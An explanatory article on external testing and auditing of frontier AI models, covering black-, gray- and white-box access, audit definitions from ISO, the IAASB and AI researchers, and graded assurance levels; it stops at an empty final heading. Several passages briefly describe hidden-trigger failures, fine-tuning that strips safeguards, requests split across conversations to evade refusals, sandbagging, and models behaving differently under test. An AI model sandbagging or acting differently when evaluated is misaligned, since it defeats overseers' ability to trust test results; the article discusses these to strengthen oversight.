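# Voluntary AI evaluation, audit and supervision: what counts as an audit, and whether current external testing qualifies

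## Outside testing of AI models: background and basic terms

In outside testing of AI models, people who do not work for an AI company examine one of its AI systems or the company itself. This usually happens in the days or weeks before the company releases a new model. The testers mostly look for dangers, checking whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives its users, and whether its safeguards hold. Almost all of this work is done under agreements between the tester and the company. It drew much more public attention in 2026, after AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into outside systems in several incidents.

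### Developers and their documents

A frontier developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the best capability available. The proposal *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while its results on a broad set of benchmarks are no more than a year behind the leader's. An unchanged model can therefore drop out of the category as the leader improves. A company that significantly extends what an existing model can do also counts as a developer, but one that only builds a product on top of a model does not.

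Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called its weights, to improve its outputs. A model checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training. Outside testers often work on a checkpoint because the finished model does not exist yet. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it has given outside groups early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model can change substantially in its last weeks before release, so the version that outsiders tested may not be the version that the public gets.

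A system card is the report a developer publishes alongside a new model, describing its behaviour, risks and test results. The developer writes the whole card, including anything about outsiders' findings. Brundage and colleagues compare it to a company's financial statements, which management prepares and someone else has to check. They found that cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little about their methods.

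A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual process in two stages. Staff first test whether the model has reached a dangerous capability, such as the ability to substantially help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

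### Evaluation, verification and assessment

Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. They define verification as checking whether a specific claim or commitment is true, and use assessment as the general term for work that includes either or both.

Suppose a developer called Larkspur releases a model and claims in its system card that the model refuses 98 of every 100 requests for help with dangerous pathogens. A group of biologists carries out an evaluation by giving the model 200 troubleshooting questions from laboratory work. It answers 130 correctly, while working virologists average 90. The result is worrying, but it does not contradict Larkspur's claim. A second group carries out verification by rerunning Larkspur's own test on the released model. It finds that the model refuses only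 91 of every 100 requests, so the claim fails. Had the group found 98, the claim would have stood, but the model might still have been dangerous, because the test requests may have been less skilful than a determined attacker's. If one firm did both jobs and wrote them up together, its report would be an assessment. To count as an audit, the work would also need criteria fixed beforehand and a conclusion on which others may rely.

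Developers have their own vocabulary for this work, which does not correspond neatly to these terms. The Frontier Model Forum gives third-party assessment three functions. In "confirmation", which is close to verification, outsiders re-run the developer's tests, review its methods, or check whether its evidence supports its conclusions. In "robustness", they apply their own methods. In "supplementation", they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks, and the Forum itself describes this as less about evaluating safety claims. The term "third-party assessment" therefore covers helping a developer as well as checking its work. OpenAI also applies it to a panel of experts who tried out biological scenarios on a model and scored its usefulness, as input to OpenAI's own risk assessment.

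### First, second and third parties

A first party is the developer examining its own model. A second party has a business relationship that gives it a stake in the result, such as a customer inspecting a supplier or a contractor the developer hires to help. A third party has no such stake.

Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) repeats an old objection to relying on first parties. It quotes Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, as saying that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Third parties are more credible but usually have less access. A table in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing under European law, lists the deepest kind of access as open to first parties and possibly second parties.

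The line between second and third party is blurry in practice, so "third party" is probably best read as a matter of degree. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. In the contract excerpts it has published, OpenAI calls the assessor the "Supplier". METR, a testing organisation, takes no payment from AI companies. But according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free use of company products give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

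### What an assessor can see

How much an outside tester can learn about a model depends on how much access the developer gives them. The terms for levels of access come from software and security testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI, and later proposals mostly build on that version.

With **black-box access**, an assessor can send the model inputs and read its outputs. If granted before release, this access lets the assessor find a dangerous ability before the public does. A developer can extend it considerably without exposing any internals, for instance by lending a "helpful-only" copy, which has not had the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The assessor can then check whether the model is unable to do something or only refuses to do it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*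 (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, and argues that the results show how the system behaves from end to end and that the tester need not understand its inner workings.

Testing a model with a finite number of queries can prove that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, prove that none does. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an assessor who samples 1,000 answers will miss it with probability 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. Failures that appear only in response to a hidden trigger are even harder to find, because the assessor would first have to guess the trigger.

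**Gray-box access** adds a partial view of the model's internals. A language model writes by giving every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a probability and then picking one. An assessor who can see those probabilities can multiply the ones for each token in a dangerous answer to calculate how likely that answer is, without waiting for the model to produce it. Charnock and colleagues also include the responses of the safety filters, which show whether the model declined a request or a separate filter blocked it. They count some fine-tuning as gray-box access too, meaning further training on examples that the assessor chooses. Safety training can leave a harmful ability dormant, and Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safeguards. An assessor who can fine-tune therefore gets a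 better idea of what a thief, or a customer allowed to modify the model, could make it do.

**White-box access** is full access to a model, including its weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer) and its gradients. Gradients show how small changes would alter the output, so an assessor can use them to search for inputs that break the safeguards, whereas a black-box tester has to search more or less blindly. The assessor can also look for evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views. A black-box tester can only collect conversations with users who call themselves conservative or liberal and look for pandering, but a white-box tester can train a simple classifier on the model's internal representations. If the classifier cannot distinguish conservative users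 from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence that the model can be relied on not to tailor its answers to the user's politics. Casper and colleagues add that such methods are imperfect and still under development.

None of this shows an assessor how the company behaves. Casper and colleagues coined a separate term for access to that kind of information, **outside-the-box access**, which covers training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the findings of internal tests. Someone with all the weights of Larkspur's model could not learn from them whether Larkspur ran the tests it promised in its safety framework, or what its managers did with a bad result.

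The labels are less settled than they look. The three main proposals sort the same permissions differently:

| Permission | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the model's chain of thought (its written intermediate reasoning) | – | black-box | gray-box |
| Testing a helpful-only copy | – | black-box | outside-the-box |
| Fine-tuning on the assessor's own data | white-box | gray-box | outside-the-box |
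| Inspecting training data | outside-the-box | separate category, "model information" | outside-the-box in one place, white-box in another |

Readers therefore learn little from the term "gray-box access" unless a report also lists what the assessor could do. The time assessors get also matters. According to Charnock and colleagues, the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. NPR reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests biological capabilities, got four days to test OpenAI's Astra model.

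Developers have reason to limit outside access to their models. Token probabilities alone can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture, and a leak of the weights would hand over the model itself. Casper and colleagues respond that assessors could run their tests through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, or work on site in a secure room, though they concede that designing such interfaces is an open problem. Official status does not guarantee access either. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, gives an external regulator called in after an incident as its typical black-box investigator. The regulator needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to get more access.

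### Who does the testing

Some outside assessors are non-profits, such as METR, which began in 2022 as a project of the Alignment Research Center and became independent in December 2023, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Others are private specialist firms, such as Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, or consultancies, such as Accenture. Brundage and colleagues still classed Apollo as a non-profit in January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency NIST, does similar work with a focus on national security. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security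 Testing*.

### Why the word "audit" matters

Calling an AI model "audited" suggests that someone independent examined it, saw enough to judge, and would have said so if the model or the company had failed. Readers therefore tend not to ask what was examined, as they probably would if told only that outsiders had "tested" the model.

Outside testing can fall short on every part of that inference. The tester may depend on the developer's goodwill for future access, and may have had only black-box access for a few days. It may also need the developer's permission to publish. OpenAI's published contract terms require assessors to submit their work for written approval before publication. The company says it uses this review to protect confidential information and check facts. The tests can still be useful. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety problems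 that developers then fixed before release. But a customer, insurer or legislator who hears that a model was "audited" may rely on assurances that no one has given.

Financial auditors have more than a century of practice, yet the public still takes an audit as a guarantee that there is no fraud, while the auditor undertakes only to give reasonable assurance. Auditors call this the expectations gap. The wording is even looser in AI. In the accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026, the companies promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by NPR, so they can keep the promise by using either one.

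Voluntary evaluation, formal audit and public supervision are different arrangements. In voluntary evaluation, the developer and the tester agree on what the tester will examine, for how long, and what it may publish. In a formal audit, an independent examiner judges evidence against set criteria and states a conclusion for others to rely on; a company may commission one by choice or because a law requires it. In public supervision, an authority continuously monitors companies and has legal powers to enter their premises, demand information and order changes, as bank examiners do. A government tester is not necessarily a supervisor. CAISI, for example, tests models under voluntary agreements, and as of May 2026 it had no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

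## What makes an examination an audit

Auditors in other fields already use definitions of an audit from two standards bodies, but neither body wrote its definition with AI models in mind. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers audits of how organisations run themselves, and the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes rules for accountants. AI researchers have mostly come up with their own definitions, which disagree even about whether a company can audit itself.

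### The definitions in the standards

ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (ISO 19011, 2026) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process". The auditor collects objective evidence and compares it with a set of requirements, called the audit criteria, to determine how far an organisation meets them. The criteria may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policies. This comparison produces findings, which the auditor considers together to reach a conclusion.

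An auditor can be "independent" in this sense and still work for the organisation being audited. ISO counts internal audits, which an organisation carries out on itself, as well as audits by an organisation's customers. ERA's *Audit*, a glossary page from the European Union's railway agency, reproduces a version of the definition with a note that auditors must, at a minimum, not be responsible for what they examine. The security staff at Larkspur, the imaginary developer whose model refuses most requests about pathogens, could therefore audit the biology team.

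Accountants have stricter rules, which appear in the IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (ISAE 3000, 2013). As the title suggests, the board reserves the word "audit" for work on financial information. For anything else, such as a company's greenhouse gas emissions, it uses "assurance engagement". Strictly speaking, then, an accountant cannot "audit" an AI model, but an assurance engagement has the features most people have in mind when they say "audit".

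An audit involves at least three parties: a responsible party, a practitioner and the intended users. Suppose a hospital group wants to know whether it can trust Larkspur's safeguards before buying access to the model. Larkspur is the responsible party, the auditor is the practitioner, and the hospital group is the intended user. Larkspur may hire the auditor and use the report, but it cannot be the only intended user. If nobody else will read the report, the auditor can still follow the same rules but must restrict the report's use to Larkspur.

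The practitioner also needs an appropriate subject matter and suitable criteria. The IAASB asks for criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and the users must be able to see them. "The model is safe" would fail on reliability, since two competent auditors could look at the same evidence and disagree. A more reliable criterion would be "The model refuses at least 95% of the requests in this test set", though the hospital group might ask whether it is complete. The practitioner must then gather evidence of sufficient quantity and appropriate quality, and give a conclusion in a written report.

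The IAASB distinguishes between two kinds of assurance engagement. In an attestation engagement, someone else measures and the practitioner checks the result, as when an auditor checks Larkspur's claim that its model refuses 98 of every 100 dangerous requests. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring. Testing a model can therefore be part of an assurance engagement, as long as the tester measures against criteria and states a conclusion.

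The board treats planning assurance work, gathering evidence and reporting the results as a skill separate from knowledge of the subject, and the person in charge needs both. This is hard to meet for AI, because people who know how to test models and people trained in assurance probably work in different organisations. An accounting firm could bring in outside experts, but it would have to check their competence and objectivity. IAASB (2026) has made narrow changes to its rules on such experts, for assurance work that begins on or after 15 December 2026.

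### Examinations that fall short of an audit

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the client and the accountant agree on a list of steps, and the accountant carries them out and reports the results. A firm might send Larkspur's model 500 listed requests and report that it refused 455. Readers have to decide whether 455 is good enough and whether these were the right requests. The IAASB excludes this kind of work from assurance, along with consulting. To turn it into assurance, the parties would need to set a threshold beforehand, say 475 refusals, and the firm would have to take responsibility for doing enough work to support a conclusion.

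In a penetration test, a company hires people to try to break into its systems. In red-teaming, testers try to provoke an AI model into bad behaviour. Both methods can prove that a weakness exists, but not that there is none.

Inspection is harder to separate from auditing. An inspector checks whether a particular thing meets requirements, such as whether the door to Larkspur's server room locks, and usually reaches a verdict. An auditor more often judges a claim or a whole way of working from a sample of evidence. The boundary is fuzzy, and ISO counts some examinations by government agencies and regulators as third-party audits.

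Certification is a decision that follows an audit. A certification body sends auditors to a company, and if they find that it meets a standard, the body issues a certificate. Companies then quote the certificate without the audit report, so readers may not know what the auditors examined.

### Definitions written for AI

Brundage and colleagues define an audit in general much as accountants do. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance that its information is accurate or that it meets applicable standards. Their definition of "frontier AI auditing" is narrower. It requires a third party to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. These two tasks correspond roughly to attestation and direct engagements.

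Brundage and colleagues also require "deep, secure access to non-public information", which neither ISO nor the IAASB includes in its definition. By this definition, a team that used only the public product and published papers could not perform a frontier AI audit, however careful it was. They argue that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. That is a good reason for auditors to want access, but less clearly a reason to make deep access part of the definition, because the access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor wants to conclude.

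Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, use the word much more loosely, for "formalized evaluation processes of AI models". They wanted evaluators to report in a standard form who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. To see how much of this evaluators already report, Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to early 2025, giving each item 0, 1 or 2 points.

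The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested, 0.35 for access and resources, and only 0.15 for the selection and payment of the auditors. Only three reports scored above zero on that last item, and all were developers' papers about their own models, two from Google and one from Cohere. The reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute all scored zero on it. Google's paper on Gemini 1.5 also had the highest average across all the items. The scores measure only how fully a report describes the work, so they do not show that Google's testing was better. The definition is wide enough to include developers' papers about their own models, which could never be audit reports under the IAASB's rules because the responsible party cannot also be the practitioner.

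The definitions compare as follows:

| | Who can do it | What they examine | Criteria and conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISO | Anyone not responsible for the thing they examine, including other staff | An organisation's management system, though the guidance can extend to other audits | Both |
| IAASB ("assurance engagement") | An independent practitioner | Anything that suits measurement against criteria | Both, with a level of assurance |
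| Brundage and colleagues | A qualified third party with deep access | A developer's claims, systems and practices | Both, with a level of assurance |
| Staufer and colleagues | Anyone, including the developer | AI models | Neither is part of the definition |

Biologists gave Larkspur's model 200 questions from laboratory work and found that it outscored virologists. Staufer and colleagues could count this as an audit. ISO and the IAASB would ask what score the biologists had set as the limit, and the biologists had not set one. Brundage and colleagues would also ask what non-public information the biologists saw. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, warned that unless people clearly understand audit practice, they struggle to verify a claim that an AI product has been audited, and that such claims may make harm worse.

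*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, places every kind of assessment on two axes, scope and independence, rather than trying to settle what an audit is. Scope is broadest in exploratory work, an open search for harms that nobody has listed. Structured work goes through a set list of harms, focused work studies one harm in depth, and specific work checks a single metric or requirement. Independence runs from a company assessing itself, through a reasonably disinterested outsider, to an examiner who faces no limits on what to ask or how to describe the findings. Bogen judges independence by whether the developer controls which systems the examiner can study, what questions the examiner can ask, and what the examiner can disclose.

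New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools using a particular measure of bias. In a May 2025 talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen described these audits as specific in scope, with medium to high independence. They make it easy to compare tools but are poor at finding forms of discrimination that nobody anticipated. A company's internal red-teaming before release, by contrast, has a broad scope and low independence, and it can find problems while there is still time to fix them.

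Bogen said she wished that auditing meant "independent verification of a specific fact pattern", but that people use the word for many other things. The ISO and IAASB definitions cover only some of the kinds of assessment she describes. Both require criteria, so a fully exploratory search is not an audit under either, even if the people doing it are completely independent. That does not make it less useful. Bogen worried that people would assume some kinds of assessment were superior and leave the others to companies' discretion.

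### Seven conditions

Taken together, these sources support seven conditions for calling an examination of an AI developer or its model an audit:

1. Independence. The auditor is not responsible for what it examines and has no stake in the result.
2. A defined subject or claim. The auditor examines a named model, system, practice or statement.
3. Criteria fixed beforehand. Before the work starts, it is clear what would count as failing.
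4. Sufficient access. The auditor can get the evidence that its conclusion needs.
5. A conclusion with a stated level of assurance. The auditor judges the subject against the criteria and tells readers how confident they can be in that judgement.
6. A report that reaches the people who rely on it, and that the developer cannot veto.
7. Accountability. Someone can hold the auditor to account for bad work.

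Both standards imply that an audit needs a defined subject, criteria and a conclusion. The criteria also need to be set beforehand, because an examiner who has already seen the results can pick a threshold that the model passes. Neither body includes the word "beforehand" in its definition, but the IAASB has the practitioner consider the criteria before accepting the work. Bogen likewise recommends that evaluators decide, before running a test, what result would be a concern.

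Deciding where the criteria should come from is harder. ISO lets auditors use an organisation's own policies, so an auditor could judge Larkspur against Larkspur's safety framework and find full compliance with weak rules. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define metrics and criteria, not just validate the company's choices, but they concede that auditing needs meaningful standards. An auditor that writes its own criteria can still meet the condition if it does so before testing and shows them to readers. The IAASB's demand for neutral criteria gives an auditor some grounds to reject rules that a company has written to make itself look good.

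Independence also follows from both standards, but the degree is disputed. The condition here is stricter than ISO's because it rules out internal audits. People outside a company have little reason to rely on one department's opinion of another. The developer may still pay the auditor, as long as the fee does not depend on the result, since the IAASB allows the responsible party to hire the auditor. Other industries have a good deal of evidence on whether such payment biases auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which draws lessons for AI from audits of companies' environmental and social records, lists selection, payment and employment by the audited company among the ways auditors have become compromised.

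The criterion of sufficient access comes mainly from the IAASB. A practitioner should accept an assurance engagement only if it expects to be able to get the evidence it needs. If the client's terms limit the work so much that the practitioner could not reach a conclusion, it must decline the work as an assurance engagement, unless the law requires it to accept. If a later restriction keeps necessary evidence out of reach, the practitioner cannot give a clean conclusion. Black-box access would be enough to confirm the refusal rate of Larkspur's released model, but not that Larkspur ran every test it promised.

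The requirement to state a level of assurance comes from accounting. ISO requires a conclusion but no stated level of assurance. The IAASB requires either "reasonable" or "limited" assurance, and Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. An examination that doesn't meet this half of the condition could still be an audit in ISO's sense, but the requirement seems worth keeping for AI because a finding of no problems is much weaker after two days of testing than after six months.

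The ban on a developer's veto is the most contested part of the list. The requirement that a report reach readers has a basis in the IAASB's definition, which requires a written report and intended users other than the responsible party. But neither standard's definition prevents a company from commissioning a report, disliking it and withholding it. *Outsider Oversight* describes this as another known problem, in which companies choose whether to share findings that a nondisclosure agreement would otherwise hide.

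A published pass is weaker evidence of adequate safeguards when developers can suppress unfavorable reports. Suppose that half of all developers have adequate safeguards, and that an auditor passes all of these but also mistakenly passes one in five of the others. If every developer gets one audit and has to publish it, then out of 100 developers, 50 adequate and 10 inadequate ones pass. A reader who sees a pass can be about 83% confident that the safeguards are adequate (50 out of 60). Now suppose that each developer can hire up to three auditors and suppress any report it dislikes. If the auditors make their mistakes independently, an inadequate developer gets at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. About 24 inadequate developers can then show a pass, as can the 50 adequate ones, so the reader's confidence should fall to about 67%. A passing report looks the same in both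 cases. Even a developer that can afford only one audit benefits from a veto, because readers can't distinguish a suppressed failure from an audit that never happened.

Under this condition, the developer must not be able to change the auditor's conclusion or stop it from reaching its intended recipients, but the full report need not be published. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors and publish redacted summaries, while boards, executives and sometimes regulators get the full report. An auditor could also send its report only to the customers who asked for it.

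Neither definition includes accountability, though the IAASB more or less assumes it, since its rules are written for practitioners who belong to a firm with quality controls and follow a code of ethics, or something at least as demanding. AI evaluation is too new for this to be assumed. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) also calls for professional auditors who follow established standards under government oversight.

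An examination can be careful even if nobody checks the examiner, but the people relying on the report cannot see the evidence, so they cannot tell whether the work was careful. They need someone who can, which could be a government agency, a professional body or a court.

Someone who rejects the ban on a veto and the demand for accountability could consistently say that an unsupervised firm had audited Larkspur, even if its report was confidential. Outsiders would have little reason to rely on that audit. But an examination without criteria or a conclusion is not an audit under either standard.

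### Whether an audit has to be compulsory

Arguably, an eighth condition is that a law must require the examination. Farley and Lansang argue that AI needs government-mandated audits. A developer that can refuse an audit can also bargain over it. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. If only careful companies volunteer, the public learns little about the others, and the careful companies bear costs that their competitors avoid.

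These are good reasons to require audits, but they do not show that a voluntary examination is not an audit. Many cloud-computing companies commission SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant gives an opinion on their controls over security and related matters. They do so mostly because customers ask. Companies also seek ISO certificates by choice, and ISO lists both certification audits and statutory audits as third-party audits. Suppose a firm examines Larkspur by agreement this year and under a new law next year, with the same staff, criteria, evidence and right to publish. It is hard to see why the second examination would be an audit if the first was not.

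A legal requirement also does not turn an examination into an audit. The IAASB allows for the possibility that a law orders an engagement when the preconditions for assurance are missing, for instance because no suitable criteria exist. A practitioner may have to do the work anyway, but it may not claim that the work complies with the standard. "Voluntary or mandatory" and "audit or not" are therefore separate questions, and examples exist for every combination:

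| | Audit | Not an audit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary | A SOC 2 report that a cloud company commissions for its customers | A penetration test that a company orders on its own network |
| Required by law | The annual audit of a listed company's accounts | A report that a law demands from an accountant although no suitable criteria exist |

Legal force still matters, because it can help an examination meet the other conditions. A developer that can hire someone else next year can put pressure on its auditor, which threatens the auditor's independence. A law can reduce that pressure, give the auditor a right to see documents, and forbid the developer to suppress the report. A contract can do some of this too, and a badly drafted law might do none of it. Checking directly for independence, access and publication makes more sense than treating legal compulsion as a sign of them.

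### Three hard cases

An examination done negligently can still be an audit. Suppose an auditor agrees to check the refusal rate that Larkspur claims for its released model, tests an old checkpoint by mistake, and wrongly reports that the claim holds. This is still an audit, because ISO lists due professional care among its principles of auditing but not in its definition of an audit, and the IAASB defines an assurance engagement by what the practitioner "aims to obtain". If negligence disqualified an examination, no audit could be negligent, and a careless auditor could answer every complaint by saying that it had not done an audit. But an auditor who read Larkspur's system card and signed the report without gathering any other evidence did not try to verify anything, so that examination is an audit only in name. Accountability is the condition that deals with negligence, since none of the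 others depends on how well the auditor did the job.

A journalist's investigation can closely resemble an audit. Suppose a reporter obtains internal messages showing Larkspur skipped a test it had promised in its safety framework, and publishes the story. She is independent and has checked a specific claim against a criterion. Her evidence supports her conclusion, Larkspur cannot veto the article, and editors and courts can hold her to account.

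The reporter's investigation falls short of an audit mainly because it was not systematic. She looked into this test because someone leaked the messages. She did not set out to check every test that Larkspur had promised, and if the company had run them all, she would have had no story. An auditor undertakes to report favourable findings as well as unfavourable ones, so a favourable audit report is more informative than a newspaper's silence. The reporter also gives no level of assurance about the rest of Larkspur's conduct. Academic researchers often use "audit" for tests that they run on a company's product without the company's permission, and some of those tests are much more systematic than this investigation.

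The third case is a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. ISO defines a management system as the connected parts of an organisation through which it establishes policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them. If Larkspur wants a certificate, an outside certification body compares its policies, records and working practices with the standard's requirements and concludes whether they conform. An accreditation body can check the certification body. The examination is clearly an audit in form, because it has independence, a defined subject, criteria, access, a conclusion and accountability. It is weaker on reporting, since the public usually sees only the certificate, and it comes without a grade of assurance.

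The certificate reveals very little about how dangerous Larkspur's model is. Suppose Larkspur and a rival both hold it. Both have put someone in charge of AI risk, and both keep records of their risk assessments and review them regularly, but only Larkspur's model can guide an amateur through growing a pathogen. The auditors could do flawless work at both companies without noticing this difference, because they examined how each company manages risk and had no criterion for which capabilities a model is allowed to have.

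The certificate is still useful, because a company with no process for handling a bad test result is probably more likely to ignore one. But a customer worried about pathogens would learn more from the result of the biologists' test of Larkspur's model than from the certificate, even though the biologists had no criteria and gave no verdict.

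## How much assurance an assessment gives

Accountants use two grades of assurance, limited and reasonable, and Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. Within each scheme, the grades differ in how much work they require and which errors they can rule out. For an AI model, any grade depends partly on whether the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, and recent models often do not.

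### Limited and reasonable assurance

The IAASB separates its two grades of assurance by engagement risk, which is the risk that the practitioner reaches the wrong conclusion when the information is materially misstated (wrong by enough to matter to its users). For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must reduce that risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the risk can stay higher, but the work must still raise users' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential". According to *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, a guide from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, the risk never falls to zero, so nobody can give absolute assurance.

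Suppose an auditor is checking Larkspur's claim that its model refuses 98 of every 100 dangerous requests. For limited assurance, the auditor would word the conclusion negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong." For reasonable assurance, the auditor would give a positive opinion: "In our opinion, the claim is correct in all material respects." The limited conclusion means only that the auditor looked and found no problem.

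For limited assurance, the auditor might ask staff how they calculated the figure and rerun a sample of the test. If something looked wrong, the auditor would have to keep investigating until it could say whether the claim was likely to be materially wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would first work out how the figure could be wrong, then design checks for each possibility. If it relied on Larkspur's controls, such as a rule against deleting bad results, it would have to test whether they worked. ICAEW says that limited assurance usually involves fewer or different tests, or smaller samples, but that the size of error that counts as material is the same for both grades.

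Limited assurance covers a wide range, so the IAASB requires the report to summarise the work and state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. ICAEW cites the example of a listed company's half-year accounts, which auditors review mostly by questioning managers and comparing figures with expectations. This light work can be enough because the auditors already know the company from its annual audit, and its bookkeeping has built-in checks. An outside tester who gets a new AI model for a few days has neither advantage, so the same amount of work probably gives less assurance.

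### How a correct finding can mislead

Brundage and colleagues warn of four "abstraction errors", in which someone treats a finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole.

In portfolio blindness, the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. Larkspur's public model might have excellent safeguards while its researchers use an internal version with no pathogen filter and much broader permissions. The favourable finding about the public model would be true, but it would not apply to the internal version.

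Configuration drift happens when the system changes after the audit, or when the audited setup never matched the public one. If Larkspur connects its model to a search engine or loosens a filter, the model may become more dangerous even though its weights stay the same.

Brundage and colleagues call the third error non-compositional safety, meaning that parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. A model might refuse to plan an attack in a single conversation but help with each step when a user spreads the steps over several conversations. The error can also overstate the risk, since strong controls around a model with worrying abilities may keep the risk low.

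The last error, boundary mismatch, concerns security. Larkspur might protect its public service well but store the weights on a poorly guarded server. A thief who copied them could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen.

They conclude that auditors should look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions. This is a good argument against drawing conclusions about a company from one model, but a weaker one against narrow audits, because a customer who uses only the public model may mostly need to know about that model.

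### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rank audits partly by how many of these errors they can rule out. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch fraud. Audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to catch deliberate deception as well.

At AAL-1, auditors examine one system. They can query several versions of the model, read its chain of thought, and switch its safety filters on and off. They run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, do some red-teaming, read a few internal documents and interview key staff. This can reveal abilities that standard testing brings out, or glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documentation. The auditors cannot tell whether staff follow the documents, because they largely take the company's word for it. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields would not count this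 work as an audit, and whether one METR review was an AAL-1 audit is disputed.

At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They get gray-box access to important systems, samples of training and testing logs, and records of decisions and past incidents. They repeat some of the company's own tests, look for sandbagging (a model deliberately underperforming), and check that the model they examined is the one the public uses. They can catch negligence and cherry-picked results in the areas they sample, but they assume those areas are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

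AAL-3 auditors have white-box access to every model and can examine any system or decision. They monitor the company continuously and review major decisions as they happen, and someone other than the company pays them. They should be able to detect most concealment, including large secret training runs, if the records of computing power are good enough. They could still miss a very sophisticated scheme, such as one in which the company tampered with the monitoring.

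AAL-4 is designed for a company that is trying hard to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, use tamper-evident logs, and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues modelled this level on the verification of arms control treaties, and think it may be needed to check an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. These auditors could still miss an entirely new method of evasion.

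| Level | Duration | Rough cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment in standard methods and protection of trade secrets |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
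| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

Unlike the accountants' grades, these levels reflect both how confident the assessor is and how much the assessment covers. An accountant could give reasonable assurance about a single narrow claim, such as Larkspur's refusal rate, after a few weeks of thorough work. That engagement would probably still count as AAL-1, because it would reveal so little about the rest of the company. A reader therefore needs to know what a conclusion covers as well as its level.

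### What a run of clean tests proves

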